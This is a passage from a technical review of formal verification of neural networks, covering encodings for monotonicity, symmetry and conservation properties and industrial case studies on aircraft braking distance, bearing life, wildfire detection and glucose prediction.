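For a continuous input, a function is monotone if its slope never has the wrong sign. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, turn this into a MILP. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds a fixed amount to the slope while it is on and nothing while it is off. The slope is therefore a linear expression in the binary variables. For the toy network it is

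2a₁ − 3a₂.

The verifier looks for the smallest slope in the domain. On [0, 3] this is −1, which occurs when both neurons are on. Setting a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 would give −3, but the constraints rule this out because no speed is both below 0.5 and above 1.5. As Liu and colleagues point out, most solvers can stop before finding the exact minimum and return a lower bound, and a lower bound of zero or more already proves that the slope is never negative.

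The slope test can give a false alarm at a crease. The toy network is monotone on [0, 1.5], but at v = 1.5 the second neuron's input is exactly 0, and Liu and colleagues' constraints allow the solver to treat the neuron as on. The solver then returns a minimum slope of −1. Ending the domain at 1.49 removes the false alarm. This extra freedom can't produce a false proof, because it can only lower the minimum.

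Another method, from *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021), visits the linear pieces one by one. It starts from the region around some input, inside which no neuron switches on or off. It then flips the state of one neuron at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any input in the domain produces the new pattern. If one does, the method adds the new region to a queue, and the search ends when the queue is empty. In each region, the sign of one coefficient shows whether the output rises or falls, so an engineer learns where the property fails as well as whether it fails. For the toy network on [0, 3], the three slopes are 0, 2 and −1, and the last applies to speeds above 1.5. The search also gives the output range, since a linear function on a bounded region reaches its minimum and maximum at corners.

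Both methods get harder when a network has several hidden layers. The slope then depends on products of binary variables, because an input affects the output along a given path only if every neuron on the path is on. Liu and colleagues show that expanding these products takes one new binary variable for each path. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons each have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, and they expect solvers to fail on such a network under a time limit such as an hour. This growth is partly due to how they write the problem. Multiplying layer by layer needs no new binary variables, because the product of a binary variable and a bounded number can be written with the same kind of inequalities as a ReLU, though the bounds get looser with every layer.

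Liu and colleagues instead split a deep network into two-layer blocks and prove that each block is monotone. If every block passes, the whole network is monotone, but some monotone networks fail this test. For example, two blocks that each reverse the order form a monotone network when stacked, yet neither block passes. Liu and colleagues therefore train networks until every block passes.

### Monotonicity from two copies

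Vidot works directly from the definition of monotonicity. The solver receives two copies of the same network, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and separate binary variables. The definition's conditions on the two inputs become linear constraints, and the final constraint is the negated property:

f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂) + ε,

where ε is a small positive number. If the solver finds values that satisfy everything, x₁ and x₂ are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the output never falls by ε or more.

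For the toy network, the verifier searches for two speeds v ≤ v′ in [0, 3] with f(v) ≥ f(v′) + ε. The four binary variables have 16 combinations, but only six are possible because each copy of the network has three regions and v cannot lie in a higher region than v′. The largest drop in output is from 2 at v = 1.5 to 0.5 at v′ = 3.

Without ε, the solver could set x₁ = x₂ and report two equal outputs as a violation. But ε also weakens the result. The toy network's output falls by 0.1 at the end of [0, 1.6], and with ε = 0.2 the verifier would find no violation. Small drops can add up if an engineer splits the domain and checks each part separately. The output could fall by almost 2 across ten adjoining intervals that each pass with ε = 0.2. A proof of this kind should therefore always include the value of ε.

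Discrete inputs are the main reason to use two copies. A runway is either dry or wet, and a network that codes these as 0 and 1 never receives 0.5. Vidot notes that such a network can be monotone on the permitted values even if its slope has the wrong sign somewhere between them. If the toy network receives only the values 0, 1 and 2, its outputs are 0, 1 and 1.5, so it is monotone. The slope test would still reject it because the output decreases as the input goes from 1.5 to 2. With two copies, the engineer restricts both inputs to the permitted values.

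Two copies of the network also allow comparisons that a single slope can't describe. For example, when a brake degrades, two of the brake counts change together, and each change can be written as a linear equation relating x₁ and x₂. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites earlier work that generalizes this by treating x₁ as no greater than x₂ if Ax₁ ≤ Ax₂ for a chosen matrix A.

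The two-copy form also suits deep networks, because the number of binary variables grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. For a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, it needs 120 binary variables, while the expanded slope needs 8,000. A query with 120 binary variables can still be hard to solve.

### Comparing everything with one reference point

Sometimes an engineer needs only a weaker property, that the output never falls below its value at a reference point. For the toy network with the reference v = 1, this anchored property is

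f(v) ≥ f(1) for every v in the domain.

The anchored property holds on [1, 2.5], where the output starts at 1, rises to 2 and returns to 1. Full monotonicity fails on the same interval because f(1.5) = 2 and f(2.5) = 1. Beyond 2.5, the anchored property fails too.

The anchored property is easier to check because the engineer can compute f(1) in advance. The query then needs only one copy of the network and one linear bound, like an output range query. This works only if the anchor fixes every input. If it fixes the speed but leaves the aircraft's weight free, the reference output changes with that weight, and the verifier needs two copies of the network that take the same aircraft weight as input.

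How much protection is lost depends on the use. If an engineer has checked by other means that the distance estimated at the reference speed is long enough to trigger an alert, the anchored property means that every higher speed in the domain also triggers it. But a crew comparing two speeds above the reference could still see a shorter estimated distance for the faster one.

Liu and colleagues show that checking monotonicity around one data point can mislead. They trained a network on COMPAS, a data set of criminal records, to predict reoffending from 13 features, four of which should only raise the risk score. For one person in the data, they varied each of the four features alone, and the score behaved correctly every time. They then found an input that scored higher than this person, although none of the four features was higher and the other nine were the same. Changing one feature had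 altered how the network responded to the others. Checks around one point cannot rule this out, but monotonicity in each feature over the whole domain does, because one can get from one input to the other by changing one feature at a time.

### Symmetry

For the mirror property c(x, −y, −ψ) = c(x, y, ψ), the verifier again gets two copies of the network. The second input has the same x as the first and the opposite y and ψ. These constraints are linear equations, so the solver can handle them without modification. The query also has fewer free variables than the monotonicity query, because the first input completely determines the second.

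A trained network will rarely satisfy the equation exactly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* makes the same point about the requirement that a secret input have no effect on the output, which trained networks typically violate by margins far too small to matter. So the engineer chooses a tolerance δ and asks the verifier to find an encounter in which c(x, y, ψ) exceeds c(x, −y, −ψ) by more than δ. If the domain is symmetric, this one query also covers the case where the second output is larger, because mirroring an encounter twice gives back the original. A steering command ω should change sign when the encounter is mirrored, so the verifier has to show that the sum of the two outputs stays between −δ and δ, which takes two queries.

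Rotations are harder to check. Turning a scene by a fixed angle, such as 90°, is linear because it maps (x, y) to (−y, x). If the angle θ is unknown, the first coordinate becomes x·cos θ − y·sin θ, which multiplies unknowns together. A linear verifier can therefore check a list of fixed angles but not all angles at once.

### Conservation and the problem of v²

Conservation concerns a single run, so one copy of the network is enough. The difficulty is in the arithmetic. The energy balance for the braking car was

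0 ≤ ½m(v₀² − v₁²) − Q ≤ 20 kJ,

where Q is the network's estimate of the heat that braking produces. A linear constraint may multiply an unknown by a fixed number but not by another unknown, and v₀² is v₀ times itself. If the mass m is also an input, the expression multiplies three unknowns.

Even if no energy escaped to the air or the tyres, the property would need a tolerance. For a 1,500 kg car that slows to 20 m/s, the correct Q is a parabola in the initial speed v₀, but a ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces. A straight line meets a parabola in at most two points, so the exact balance fails at almost every speed, however well the network is trained. For initial speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, the best single straight piece is wrong by up to 9.4 kJ, and the best ten equal pieces by up to 0.09 kJ. The tolerance must be at least as large as the lowest error possible with the network's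 number of pieces, or every such network will fail.

To check the balance with a linear verifier, an engineer can replace v₀² with a new variable s and bound s with straight lines above and below the parabola. Over an interval of 1 m/s, the upper line exceeds v₀² by at most 0.25 m²/s², which corresponds to 0.19 kJ for this car. The verifier then has to prove the balance for every permitted s, including the true value. If it returns a counterexample, s may not equal v₀² there, so the engineer should recompute the balance at that input before concluding that the network violates it.

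Changing the inputs may be simpler. If the network receives the two kinetic energies E₀ and E₁ instead of speeds, the property becomes 0 ≤ E₀ − E₁ − Q ≤ 20 kJ, which is linear. If it receives both energies and speeds, the engineer again has to deal with linked inputs.

### Networks that should satisfy a differential equation

Many conservation laws relate rates of change, so they are written as differential equations. A physics-informed neural network predicts a quantity as a function of time and sometimes position. Its training penalizes the residual, the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy the equation. Training usually measures the residual only at sampled points. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a small residual at finitely many points does not certify the predicted values.

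In *Certified machine learning* (2022), Hillebrecht and Unger derive a rigorous upper bound on the prediction error when the law is an ordinary differential equation, which involves rates of change in time only. They apply the bound to two toy problems, one from control. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) also aims to certify the errors of such networks.

A limit on the residual can imply a limit on the error. Suppose a network predicts a braking car's speed over time, and the true deceleration is constant at μg. If the network starts at the right speed and its predicted deceleration is never wrong by more than 0.1 m/s², its predicted speed is wrong by at most 0.4 m/s after four seconds. When the deceleration depends on the speed, an early error can cause later ones, and the error can grow much faster. In both cases the limit on the residual has to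 hold at every moment, so a verifier again has to prove it over a whole domain.

### Why the worst case is hard

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that checking monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Any violation therefore has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, but there is probably no fast method that always proves that no violation exists. The certificate lists whether each neuron is on or off in both copies of the network. With these states fixed, checking for a violation is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

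The hardness proof builds a network from a logical formula. For a formula with true-or-false variables, the paper constructs a ReLU network g with values between 0 and 1 that is zero everywhere exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and forms

ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is zero everywhere, the output is always zero, which counts as monotone. If g(z) = c > 0 for some z, the output falls from c at t = 0 to zero at t = c. Proving that the output never falls as t rises is therefore equivalent to proving that the formula has no solution, which no known method does quickly for every formula. The paper acknowledges that earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already established co-NP-completeness for ReLU monotonicity. It adds an explicit construction that uses only ReLU neurons and extends to other activations.

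According to a remark in the paper, checking monotonicity is harder for smooth S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid. It is at least as hard as any problem in the class ∀ℝ, whose typical question is whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. This class contains co-NP and is probably larger, because listing which neurons are on no longer reduces the rest of the problem to linear arithmetic. The paper gives this as the reason monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise-linear networks or don't guarantee an answer.

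Liu and colleagues take the second approach for smooth activations. They divide each neuron's input range into intervals and replace the activation's slope on each interval with its smallest or largest value there, whichever lowers the network's total slope. This gives a lower bound on the total slope. If the bound is zero or more, the network is monotone. If it is negative, the network may still be monotone, because the intervals may be too wide.

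### What limits verification in practice

The size of the network sets the number of binary variables. Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical when there are too many, such as 1,000. Their test of a two-layer network with 100 neurons in its first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine. Vidot's braking network has two hidden layers of 30 and 29 neurons, so a two-copy query has 118 binary variables. The full analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop. It covered 10,800 pairs of brake states, many of which Vidot split into smaller boxes to measure where the property fails.

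A wider domain makes a query harder because more neurons can change state within it. On [0, 1.5], the toy network's second neuron contributes nothing, so the solver can drop it and its binary variable. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to larger networks, removing every neuron whose crease misses the domain before the search begins. If M neurons remain, the search may have to check all 2^M patterns, but in practice most patterns are impossible. One of the paper's examples has 20 neurons and two inputs, which allows about a million patterns but produces only 91 regions in the square it examines.

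The number of free inputs matters for a similar reason. With two inputs, one hidden layer of 20 neurons can divide the input space into at most 211 regions, but with five inputs the limit is 21,700. An engineer can fix some inputs and run a separate query for each of their values, as Vidot does with the brake states. This makes each query smaller, but each fixed input multiplies the number of queries.

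The running time also depends on the answer, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample but has to account for every region in the domain to prove that a property holds. Xu and colleagues checked 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, against requirements on how the networks rank possible manoeuvres. For two requirements, they found violations in every faulty network in the first region visited, while for another it took about 10,000 regions to find violations in most of the faulty networks.

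## Formal verification of trained estimators and detectors

Three industrial teams have run queries of this kind on networks trained for real equipment. One network estimates an aircraft's braking distance, another how long a bearing will last, and the third detects wildfires from the air. The properties are all easy to believe. The studies differ mainly in how much of the input domain the teams could check.

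### The braking-distance network

Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) first presented the Airbus study in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*. Vidot's thesis gives the details, and Ducoffe and colleagues published the journal version in 2024. An industrial research team supplied the network already trained. It has 13 discrete inputs and two continuous ones.

Ten of the discrete inputs describe the brakes. The aircraft has two brakes on each side, each in one of five modes. From best to worst, the modes are normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. For each mode, the network receives the number of brakes in that mode and the difference between the left and right counts. These numbers determine the two modes on each side, but not which brake is in which mode. Each side has 15 possible combinations of modes, so the aircraft has 15 × 15 = 225 brake states.

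The property is that the estimated distance should not fall when only the brakes deteriorate. The 225 states form 25,200 pairs, but one state is clearly worse than the other in only 10,800 of them.

### Measuring how much of the domain fails

Vidot wanted to know where the network violates monotonicity and how much of the domain is affected, whereas a verifier that stopped at its first counterexample would show only that the network is not monotone. The thesis explains the method using a simpler network with inputs for speed, weight and runway condition. At the same speed and weight, this network should never give a shorter distance for a wet runway than for a dry one. The combinations of speed and weight that fail this comparison cover an unknown share ω of the speed-weight plane.

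The algorithm divides the plane into cells and runs a MILP solver up to twice on each. The first run searches for a violation of the property. If none exists, the property holds throughout the cell. Otherwise, the second run searches for a combination at which the property holds. If none exists, the whole cell fails; otherwise, the cell is mixed. The share of cells that fail completely is a lower bound on ω, and adding the share of mixed cells gives an upper bound. The algorithm then splits the mixed cells and repeats the process on the smaller cells.

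In the thesis's toy example, the whole plane starts as one mixed cell, so ω could be anything from 0 to 1. The second round splits the plane into four cells. Three fail completely and one is mixed, so the bounds become 0.75 and 1. The third round has 16 cells, but the solver only needs to examine the four that came from the mixed cell. One of them fails, two are mixed and one is clean. The lower bound is now 12/16 + 1/16 = 0.8125, and adding the two mixed cells gives an upper bound of 0.9375.

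More rounds of splitting can only tighten the bounds, because a cell that fails completely still fails after a split, and the parts of a mixed cell cannot cover more area than the cell did. If the solver runs out of time on a cell, counting that cell as mixed keeps the bounds valid. The upper bound leaves out drops in the estimated distance smaller than ε, because the solver does not search for them.

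For the real network, each of the 10,800 ordered pairs of brake states started as one cell covering all values of the other five inputs. The second round separated the 24 combinations of the remaining discrete inputs. The last three rounds divided the range of the two continuous inputs into 25, 100 and then 400 equal boxes.

| Round | Cells in the full partition | Lower bound on violated share | Upper bound on violated share |
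|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The network therefore violates the brake property for between 1.39% and 1.61% of the space of comparisons. These figures do not cover runway condition, which appears only in the toy example.

In the first round, the upper bound of 11.57% corresponds to 1,250 pairs of brake states with at least one violation. The solver proved the property for the other 9,550 pairs, for all values of the remaining inputs. The lower bound of 0.03% corresponds to three pairs that violate the property whatever the other inputs are. The violations therefore lie in about a ninth of the pairs, where they fill between 12% and 14% of the space.

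Because only the mixed cells were split, the solver had to examine roughly 940,000 cells over the five rounds, based on the percentages in the table, compared with more than 100 million in the finest partition. The whole analysis took under ten hours, so the solver processed at least 26 cells a second.

The number of rounds worth running depends on the requirement. An engineer who has to show that the violated share is below 2% can stop after the third round. That round also shows that the network would fail a 1% limit.

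### What a map of violations is good for

Vidot calls demanding a network with no violations "a very drastic approach". Methods that force a network to be monotone can make it less accurate, and an estimator that greatly overestimates every distance is of little use to an airline. An engineer who knows which boxes contain violations can instead use a simpler, trusted function in those boxes. To help brake experts judge the failures, a diagram in the thesis shows the brake states as points joined by lines, one for each possible deterioration, and highlights the lines where the property fails.

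This argument is reasonable, and for a network with few continuous inputs the map is precise enough to act on. However, the map shows which pairs of outputs contradict each other, but not which outputs are wrong. Suppose the network estimates 1,500 m with one altered brake and 1,450 m after that brake bursts. If the first estimate is too long, the crew is merely cautious, but if the second is too short, the aircraft may overrun the runway. Comparing the two estimates cannot reveal which error occurred, although checking them against the reference braking model could.

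Without that extra check, the trusted function would have to take over for both states in every violating pair. The 1,250 violating pairs involve at least 51 of the 225 brake states, because 50 states form only 1,225 pairs, and they may involve all of them. The trusted function would be needed only for some speeds and weights in each state, but it could still cover much more than 1.6% of the domain.

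The violated share also doesn't account for how often a situation occurs or how wrong the network is. An aircraft with four normal brakes is by far the most common case, but it counts as only one of 225 states. A drop of 1 m counts as much as a drop of 200 m. Vidot plans to account for size by adding up the drops over the violating region, which would distinguish a network with many trivial violations from one with a few large ones.

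### The remaining life of a bearing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarizes an April 2023 report by the agency and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. The network in the report estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, which is how much longer they can stay in service. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so people have more time to notice an error than they would with a wrong braking distance.

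Collins looked for properties because two standard checks on aviation software do not work for neural networks, a problem Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Engineers normally show that their tests exercise every part of the program, but a handful of inputs can exercise every part of a network without revealing anything about unintended behaviour. Engineers also trace each part of the program to a requirement, but no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement. The ForMuLA team therefore checked the network's behaviour directly, for stability, robustness and monotonicity.

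Cofer uses "stability" for what most verification researchers call robustness. "Robustness" here refers to inputs near the edge of the range in which the system is supposed to work. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes a stability requirement for surrogates as a condition on the worst disturbed input. Let X be the original input and Ω the set of inputs Z within 5% of it. Each output fᵢ(Z) has to stay between a lower limit lᵢ(X) and an upper limit uᵢ(X), so the requirement is

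max over Z in Ω and all i of max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)) ≤ 0.

For example, the limits for a bearing with an estimated 100 hours left might be 90 and 110 hours. If a 5% disturbance can raise the estimate to 112 hours, the expression is at least 2 and the property fails.

Monotonicity has a clearer physical basis than stability, because a more worn bearing should not have a longer estimated life. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) formalizes both properties for a convolutional network that estimates remaining life from condition indicators, such as a measure of vibration, produced by sensors on the equipment. The network applies the same small set of weights at many positions in a window of indicator readings over time. The paper also uses "monotonicity" for the readings of one indicator within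 such a window, where it describes how the bearing degrades rather than how the network's output behaves.

Kirov and colleagues replace each global property, which covers the whole domain, with a set of local ones defined around the points of the test data set, and encode these as linear constraints. A version of the problem is also a public benchmark. The competition report *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes three convolutional networks with different numbers of filters and input sizes. All three were trained on the same recordings of components that wore out during flight.

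A script picks random points from the test data and generates queries around them. For robustness, it perturbs between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. For monotonicity, it shifts inputs by 5% to 20%. These queries resemble the anchored property from the previous section, with the test point as the reference. The benchmark also has "if-then" properties, which require the output to stay within a plausible range when the inputs are within a given range. For instance, a bearing with low readings on every indicator should not have an estimated life close to zero. The competition still uses the benchmark with these settings, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

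Queries are much harder to verify when the disturbance is larger and affects more inputs, because more neurons can switch state and the verifier may have to consider them in combination. A 5% disturbance on two inputs leaves most neurons in the same state as at the test point, while a 40% disturbance on 16 inputs allows many more to switch. EASA lists the scalability of verification tools as an open challenge, especially for networks with many inputs.

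### Combining fast proofs with simulation

Kirov and colleagues combine abstract interpretation with a search for counterexamples by simulation. Abstract interpretation takes a range of inputs and computes, for each layer of the network, a range that is certain to contain every possible value. This is fast, but the ranges are often too wide.

The toy network from the previous section, f(v) = ReLU(2v − 1) − ReLU(3v − 4.5), shows why. For v from 0 to 3, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 5 and the second's between 0 and 4.5. If the method treats the neurons separately, the tightest bounds it can give for f(v) are −4.5 and 5, but the true range is 0 to 2. The bounds are loose because they don't account for the fact that the first neuron reaches 5 only when the second reaches 4.5.

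Suppose the property is f(v) ≤ 2. On [0, 1.5], the second neuron stays at 0 and the first never exceeds 2, so these simple bounds prove the property. On [1.5, 3], they give an upper limit of 5, which is too loose to prove it. A simulation can then try individual inputs in search of an output above 2, but it will not find one because the property is true, so the query remains open. If the property were f(v) ≤ 1.9, trying v = 1.52 would refute it. The two methods complement each other because the bounds can only prove a property and simulation can only refute one, but both may fail to settle a property that is true by a small margin.

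### Realistic inputs

Even proving a property around every test point leaves most of the domain unchecked. For a network with 16 inputs that each range from 0 to 1, a proof that holds when every input changes by up to 0.1 in either direction covers a box containing 0.2¹⁶ of the domain, or about 7 parts in a trillion. A million non-overlapping boxes would cover less than 0.001%. The Airbus analysis avoided this problem because only two inputs were continuous. Dividing each of their ranges into 20 parts gives 400 boxes, but the same division of 16 inputs would give more than 10²⁰. Kirov and colleagues leave the question of how well local results represent the global property to future work.

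Measuring the gap by the volume of the domain exaggerates it, because most combinations of inputs never occur. For example, three successive readings of one vibration indicator might be 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05. If each can vary by up to 20%, the verifier's search also covers 1.20, 0.82 and 1.26, which would mean that the bearing got worse, recovered and then got worse again. A counterexample there may be as irrelevant as one in which a car's speed rises without any change in its kinetic energy.

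Some unrealistic inputs are easy to exclude. For example, an engineer could use a linear constraint to require each reading to be at least as high as the one before it, with an allowance for small decreases caused by noise. More complicated patterns are harder to write down, so Cofer proposes finding them from the data by computing the lower-dimensional surface (or "manifold") near which real inputs lie and choosing tests on it. But a new kind of damage or a broken sensor could produce readings far from that surface, so Cofer's list of methods also includes monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data while the system is running.

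The same slides report another Collins check, on a Boeing network that plans manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft. A verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

Cofer expects certification to begin with networks that have either low criticality or a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. The braking-distance network nearly fits this description, but image-processing networks do not, because nobody can list all realistic images the way Airbus could list brake states.

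### A stronger fire signal

Refaeli and colleagues studied such a network in an airborne system from the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems. The system looks for new wildfires with infrared sensors. One network scans the images and cuts out suspicious regions. A second network, the one studied, receives two 25 × 25 pixel images of each region, one from before the suspected fire and one current, and returns a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system issues an alert. The second network has 92,481 parameters, about 65 times as many as the Airbus network.

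The detector's training and test images come from a simulator that adds an artificial fire to a real recording without one. Given a pair of background images b, the simulator leaves the earlier image unchanged and adds αt to the current one, where t is the fire's pattern and α is its intensity. If α increases and everything else stays the same, the network's confidence that a fire is present should not decrease.

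Refaeli and colleagues express this property by putting an extra layer in front of the network, because giving each pixel its own range would let the verifier brighten one part of the fire while dimming another, or change the landscape behind it. The layer has a single input, the intensity s, and outputs both images, with s·t added to the current one. Its weights are the fire pattern t and its added constants are the background. For example, if three pixels have background values of 10, 12 and 11 and the fire pattern is 0, 4 and 1, the layer outputs 10, 12 + 4s and 11 + s. The result is an ordinary network with one input instead of 1,250 pixel values, and existing verifiers accept it without modification.

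The study checks the anchored form of the property. Let f(s) be the confidence at intensity s, with 1 as the baseline. The query is whether

f(s) ≥ f(1) for every s from 1 to 2.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, resolved all 2,011 queries, one for each combination of background and fire pattern. It proved the property for 1,134 of them (56.4%) and found a counterexample for 877 (43.6%). The average query took just under four minutes on one processor. The network is large for exact verification, but the queries were manageable because each varies only one number. This moves the image along a straight line, which crosses far fewer boundaries between the network's linear regions than a box of images would.

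All 877 refuted cases also violate full monotonicity, and the 1,134 proved cases may violate it too. The proofs cover intensities only up to twice the baseline, although the paper defines consistency over every intensity above the baseline.

The seriousness of the 877 counterexamples is harder to judge. The query has no tolerance, so a drop in confidence from 0.990 to 0.989 counts as a violation. Because the two sides are equal by definition at s = 1, even a rounding error there could count as one. A drop matters most if it takes the score below τ, because the system would then detect a fire and miss a brighter one in the same place. The anchored property does not involve τ, so a refutation alone does not show that this happened.

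Some of the counterexamples might not be mistakes, for the same reason as with the faulty speed sensor. The detector has to recognize fires that are only slightly stronger than the background. If very bright points in its training data usually came from something else, such as sunlight reflected off a roof, lower confidence could be the right response. Refaeli and colleagues treat the counterexamples as weaknesses, look for the background textures and fire patterns that cause them, and use the results to choose new training data. This is sensible, but the other explanation is worth checking before forcing the confidence to rise.

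### Blur and a second network

The other property is more closely tied to missed fires. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread depends on the fire's exact position. If the fire is in the centre of a pixel, much of the energy falls on that pixel, while if it is at a corner, the four adjoining pixels receive equal shares. The spread also varies between sensors because of small manufacturing differences.

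Refaeli and colleagues describe each case with four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, a blur parameter σ and the intensity I. The detector's score must stay at or above τ for every permitted combination. The engineers had chosen τ to limit false alarms on recorded flights. They had also used random simulations to find the lowest intensity that the detector handles satisfactorily, and this became the lower bound on I.

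The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function that computes the blur, but the verifier does not support some of its operations, so the researchers trained another network to approximate the function. This blur network turns the four numbers into 25 pixel values, a fixed layer inserts them into the background image, and the detector processes the result. The verifier treats the whole chain as one network with four inputs.

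| Result | Stronger signal | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Refuted | 877 | 212 |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a refutation | 212 s | 44 s |

The blur queries ran on graphics processors with a four-hour limit per query, so the times in the two columns are not directly comparable. The paper's description of the setup gives 1,698 blur queries, but its results section gives 2,011, which matches the sum of the three outcomes.

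About 62% of the blur queries timed out. The paper's average time over all queries, 2,188 seconds, understates their difficulty because it matches the data only if timeouts count as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as the full four hours raises the average to about 3.1 hours. The timeouts are probably not a random sample of the queries, since the verifier found counterexamples in under a minute on average but took more than two hours to complete proofs. The property could plausibly hold in many of the unresolved cases, with proofs too long to finish in time, but that does not justify counting them as safe.

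The 212 refutations are more worrying than most of the 877 for the stronger signal. Each describes a fire that would score below the alert threshold, even though its position and blur are plausible and the system is supposed to detect fires of that intensity. The random simulations had not led the engineers to rule out this range of intensities.

Both the proofs and the refutations depend on the blur network, which nobody has verified. Refaeli and colleagues consider its errors negligible because they were below the sensor's noise level on the training and validation samples. But the errors could be larger for other combinations of the four inputs, and even an error below the noise level could push a score near the threshold across it. A property proved for the chain of networks may therefore not hold for the manufacturer's function.

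Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the blur network in future work. If they can prove that none of its 25 outputs is wrong by more than some amount e, they could add an independent error between −e and e to each pixel and repeat the queries. A proof would then cover the manufacturer's function as well. It would also require more computation, since the verifier would have to handle 29 free inputs rather than four.

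### Comparing the failure rates

The failure rates of 43.6% for the fire detector and 1.6% for the braking network are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Refaeli and colleagues count a sample as refuted if the confidence drops below the baseline at any intensity between 1 and 2, while Vidot measures the share of the space in which the comparison fails. If Vidot counted every pair of brake states with at least one violation, the failure rate would be 11.57%. Alternatively, Refaeli and colleagues could measure, for each sample, how much of the interval from 1 to 2 has confidence below the baseline. This should take little computation because there is only one input.

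The proofs also differ in what they cover. The Airbus bounds apply to every permitted combination of the 15 inputs, including untested ones. Each proof for the fire detector applies to one background and one fire pattern, so a new background needs a new query. If the 2,011 samples are representative of what the aircraft will encounter, the violation rate for new samples should be within about two percentage points of 43.6%. That statistical estimate would be useful, but it would not guarantee the result for any particular new image.

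In both studies, the property is highly plausible. Worse brakes should not shorten the estimated distance, and a brighter fire should not look less like a fire to the detector. Refaeli and colleagues describe their networks as already integrated into the operational system, so the detector had passed whatever tests that required. Those tests measured how often it was right, and a network can score well on them without learning the rule.

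## Experiments that impose the property during training

The Airbus, Collins and Elbit networks learned from examples, and the engineers looked for violations afterwards. An engineer who knows the rule beforehand can also build it into the training. The simplest way is to add a penalty for violations to the error that training minimizes, and to keep raising the penalty until the network passes verification. Another way is to choose an architecture that satisfies the rule for any weights.

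Researchers have tested several of these designs on blood glucose prediction for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump, and a program that predicts glucose and sets the dose. All else equal, more insulin should lower the predicted glucose. A network that breaks this rule could cause the pump to give insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low, which can lead to coma or death.

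### Accurate networks that get insulin backwards

In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) trained three small ReLU networks on patient records from a clinical trial. Each network receives seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past 30 minutes and predicts glucose an hour ahead. The "ordinary" network connects all inputs to all first-layer neurons. The "split" network processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer, as physiological models do. The "constrained" network is a split network whose weights must satisfy the insulin rule.

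| Network | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 63% |
| Split | 47 | 62% |
| Constrained | 46 | 61% |
| Repeat the last reading | 56 | 58% |

The three networks are about equally accurate, but two of them break the rule badly. Kushner and colleagues used a two-copy encoding to find the largest effect of an extra 0.1 unit of insulin, which is about the size of a background dose. In the two counterexamples they print, the extra insulin raised the predicted glucose by about 26 mg/dL. The normal range is only 70 to 180 mg/dL.

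One counterexample for the split network uses a real patient's glucose readings, which drift from 81 to 72 and then drop to 43 mg/dL, a dangerously low value. The network predicts 181 mg/dL an hour later. If the patient had received 0.1 unit more insulin 15 minutes earlier, it would predict 208 mg/dL, so a controller that relied on this network would use insulin to raise glucose.

Kushner and colleagues first let the verifier use any glucose readings between 40 and 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 mg/dL in five minutes. Some of the resulting counterexamples looked unrealistic, so they repeated the search with 10,800 recorded glucose traces. The worst violations were about as large as before. The real trace above would have been excluded from the first search because its last drop is 29 mg/dL. The verifier still chose the insulin doses in the second search, so its counterexamples are not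 complete patient records.

The likely cause is an omitted variable, the meal. People take a large dose of insulin before eating, the meal raises their glucose, and the network receives the dose but not the meal. Kushner and colleagues removed examples with a recorded meal between the last input and the predicted reading, but meals during the 30-minute input window, or meals that nobody recorded, could still make insulin appear to raise glucose.

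A network can forecast the next hour with fairly low error even if it gets the direction of insulin's effect wrong, because about 98% of the insulin values in the data are below 0.1 unit and the effect of a mealtime dose typically takes one to two hours to appear.

### Penalizing the wrong slope

Liu and colleagues, whose slope test appeared earlier, also use slopes in training. Their method minimizes

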